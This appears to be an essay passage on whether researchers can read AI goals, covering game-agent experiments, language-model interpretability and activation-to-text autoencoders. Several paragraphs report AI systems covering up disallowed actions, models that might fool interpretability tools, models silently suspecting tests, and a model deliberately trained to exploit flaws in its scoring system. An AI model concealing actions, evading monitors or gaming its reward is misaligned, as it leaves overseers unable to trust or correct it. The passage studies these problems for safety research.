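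In mathematics, people can get far by checking an AI's results alone. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) recounts that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People could trust the result without knowing how the system had found it, and their simpler proofs did not have to follow its reasoning. Go players similarly worked out their own explanation of the early 3-3 invasion. But a proof's correctness doesn't depend on its author's goals, so people can't learn those goals by understanding the proof.

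Training also doesn't reward a game program for misleading the people who study it. Libratus bluffed its opponents at poker, but its training never depended on what a researcher might conclude from its strategy. People can still misread such a program, as they did when they failed to notice for years that KataGo misjudged some groups of stones.

Nobody can assume that newer AI systems won't try to deceive the people studying them. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude and other systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah's plan for catching bad goals before a system's release depends on the system not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. Olah and his coauthors also warned against training a model to look right when examined with those tools, because it might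 learn to fool them instead of learning to reason well.

### Agents whose goals were in doubt

A few experiments with much weaker game agents come closer to the problem of reading an unknown goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles well, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

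Watching the agent in training could never have revealed this. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the agent wants the coin or wants to reach the end. Both goals predict the same behaviour when the coin is at the end, so the odds are still even after a million levels. Now suppose the coin is near the middle, where an agent that wants it would miss it 5% of the time and an agent heading for the end would miss it 80% of the time. If the agent misses the coin once, the odds become 16 to 1 in favour of the end, or about 94%. One informative level is worth more than any number of ordinary ones, but the observer has to think of moving the coin. (These percentages are invented.)

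Looking inside the network doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had already identified features in a CoinRun network that responded to coins, enemies and saws. Editing the network could make the agent worse at avoiding a particular hazard, so the features did affect its play. But a coin detector is useful to an agent with either goal. During training the coin always appeared just before the reward, so detecting coins helps a network predict rewards even if the agent simply runs to the right.

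Alexander Turner and colleagues studied an agent with a less consistent preference in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Langosco's team had trained the agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and it was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close. Neither goal alone fully described the agent's behavior, and Turner and colleagues concluded that it had several goals whose influence depended on the situation.

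They then found eleven channels in the middle of the network that tracked the cheese's location. By changing the activity in these channels, they could often send the agent to a square of their choice, though this worked less well for squares far from its usual route to the corner. They could also make the agent behave much as if the cheese weren't there by subtracting the cheese's effect on the network's activity.

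This second technique suggests a way around the problem with CoinRun. Researchers could remove the coin from the network's internal activity instead of moving it in the level. An agent pursuing the coin should then lose its way, while one heading for the end of the level should carry on. But they would still have to suspect that the coin mattered and know where the network represents it. Turner and colleagues looked for a representation of the cheese because they knew how the agent had been trained, and they did not find an equally clear representation of the corner.

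Researchers have had more success reading an AI's plans than its goals. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target square. The boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that had learned Sokoban without a built-in search procedure. They fitted probes to predict which direction the agent would next step onto each square from, and which direction it would next push a box off that square. Together, the predictions mapped the agent's intended route, often well before it moved.

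The agent revised the map as it computed, extending routes from boxes and from targets until they met, and replacing routes that would not work. When Bush and colleagues changed the network's activity to represent a different route, the agent often followed that route, so the map helped determine its moves.

However, the agent's terminal goal was already known, because the point of Sokoban is to put boxes on targets. The probes revealed its instrumental goals in more detail than Sadler and Regan could get from AlphaZero's games. In CoinRun, a similar map would show a route ending at both the coin and the right-hand wall, so nobody could tell from the map alone which of the two the agent was heading for. Reading plans would be more useful for spotting a harmful step before the system takes it, whatever its terminal goal.

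### How well researchers can read language models

Language models are a different test from AlphaZero. They learn from human text, so it is less surprising if they use human concepts, but their goals are often unclear.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is optimistic about understanding neural networks. His paper *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) reports a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The study counts each neuron, a single unit of the network, as two "poles", one for positive and one for negative activity. About 90% of the poles seem to have one main job and another 7% two related jobs, while 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata says the exact figures depend on what counts as one job. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found that only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model were interpretable. The comparison is rough because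 both the models and the methods have changed.

Some of the earlier pessimism came from neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things, such as a famous one in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a more technical case that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Their coauthor Thomas McGrath led the search for human concepts in AlphaZero.

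If Cammarata is right, Yudkowsky's claim that a language model's contents would be almost untranslatable is wrong for at least one current model. Others doubt that the essay shows that much. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who led the CoinRun study with Cammarata, says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

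These estimates can both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is very different from knowing what thousands of them do together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, a word or part of a word, to keep their predictions almost as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons, so it still needs about 20 times as many per token. A goal that depends on how these neurons interact could be hard to find even if someone had correctly labelled each one.

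In 2019 Olah hoped that people could eventually translate a whole network into readable code, even if it was as long as the Linux kernel. Two leading teams have since moved away from such aims. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where Olah now works. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

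Developers who want to know what a model is thinking increasingly have to look inside it, partly because models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

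Anthropic has had more success with translating a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first describes a piece of internal activity in text, and the second reconstructs the activity from that description alone. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original activity and the reconstruction, so it rewards descriptions that contain enough information to rebuild the activity. After training, the reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variation in the original activity.

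Descriptions of this kind have already explained some strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had mistaken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in Russian. These examples let them check the explanation against something outside the network, as they could in a game.

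The descriptions can also be wrong. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might mention a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several descriptions. The reconstructions miss 20–40% of the variation, and the missing part may be important even if the rest scores highly. Lindsey's team uses such tools to monitor models but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

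Researchers have no correct answers to compare with when they study beliefs that a model does not express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know when Claude suspected that it was being tested but did not say so. They checked how often the descriptions mentioned testing, and found that they did so more often during real tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the tests were made more realistic. This is good evidence that the method picks up something related to suspicion, though it can't confirm any single reading.

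Researchers can check whether they have read a model's goal correctly if they planted the goal themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. One supposed flaw was that the system gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate even where it didn't belong. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, and three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave AI agents the same kind of task, and agents that could read descriptions of the model's activity found the cause more often than those using other methods.

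This is the best evidence so far that people can read a goal they were not told about, though it draws little on the research on games. But the researchers had taught the model its objective through documents in plain English, so the goal consisted of human concepts from the start. AlphaZero presented the opposite difficulty, because its goal was known but its concepts were unfamiliar. A team could combine the two difficulties by training a Go engine from scratch with a small secret reward besides winning, such as one for keeping a particular corner unsettled. It could then ask professionals and interpretability researchers to work out the reward from the engine's games and its network. Because the team would know the answer, it could also measure how much harder the task became as the engine grew stronger than the people studying it.
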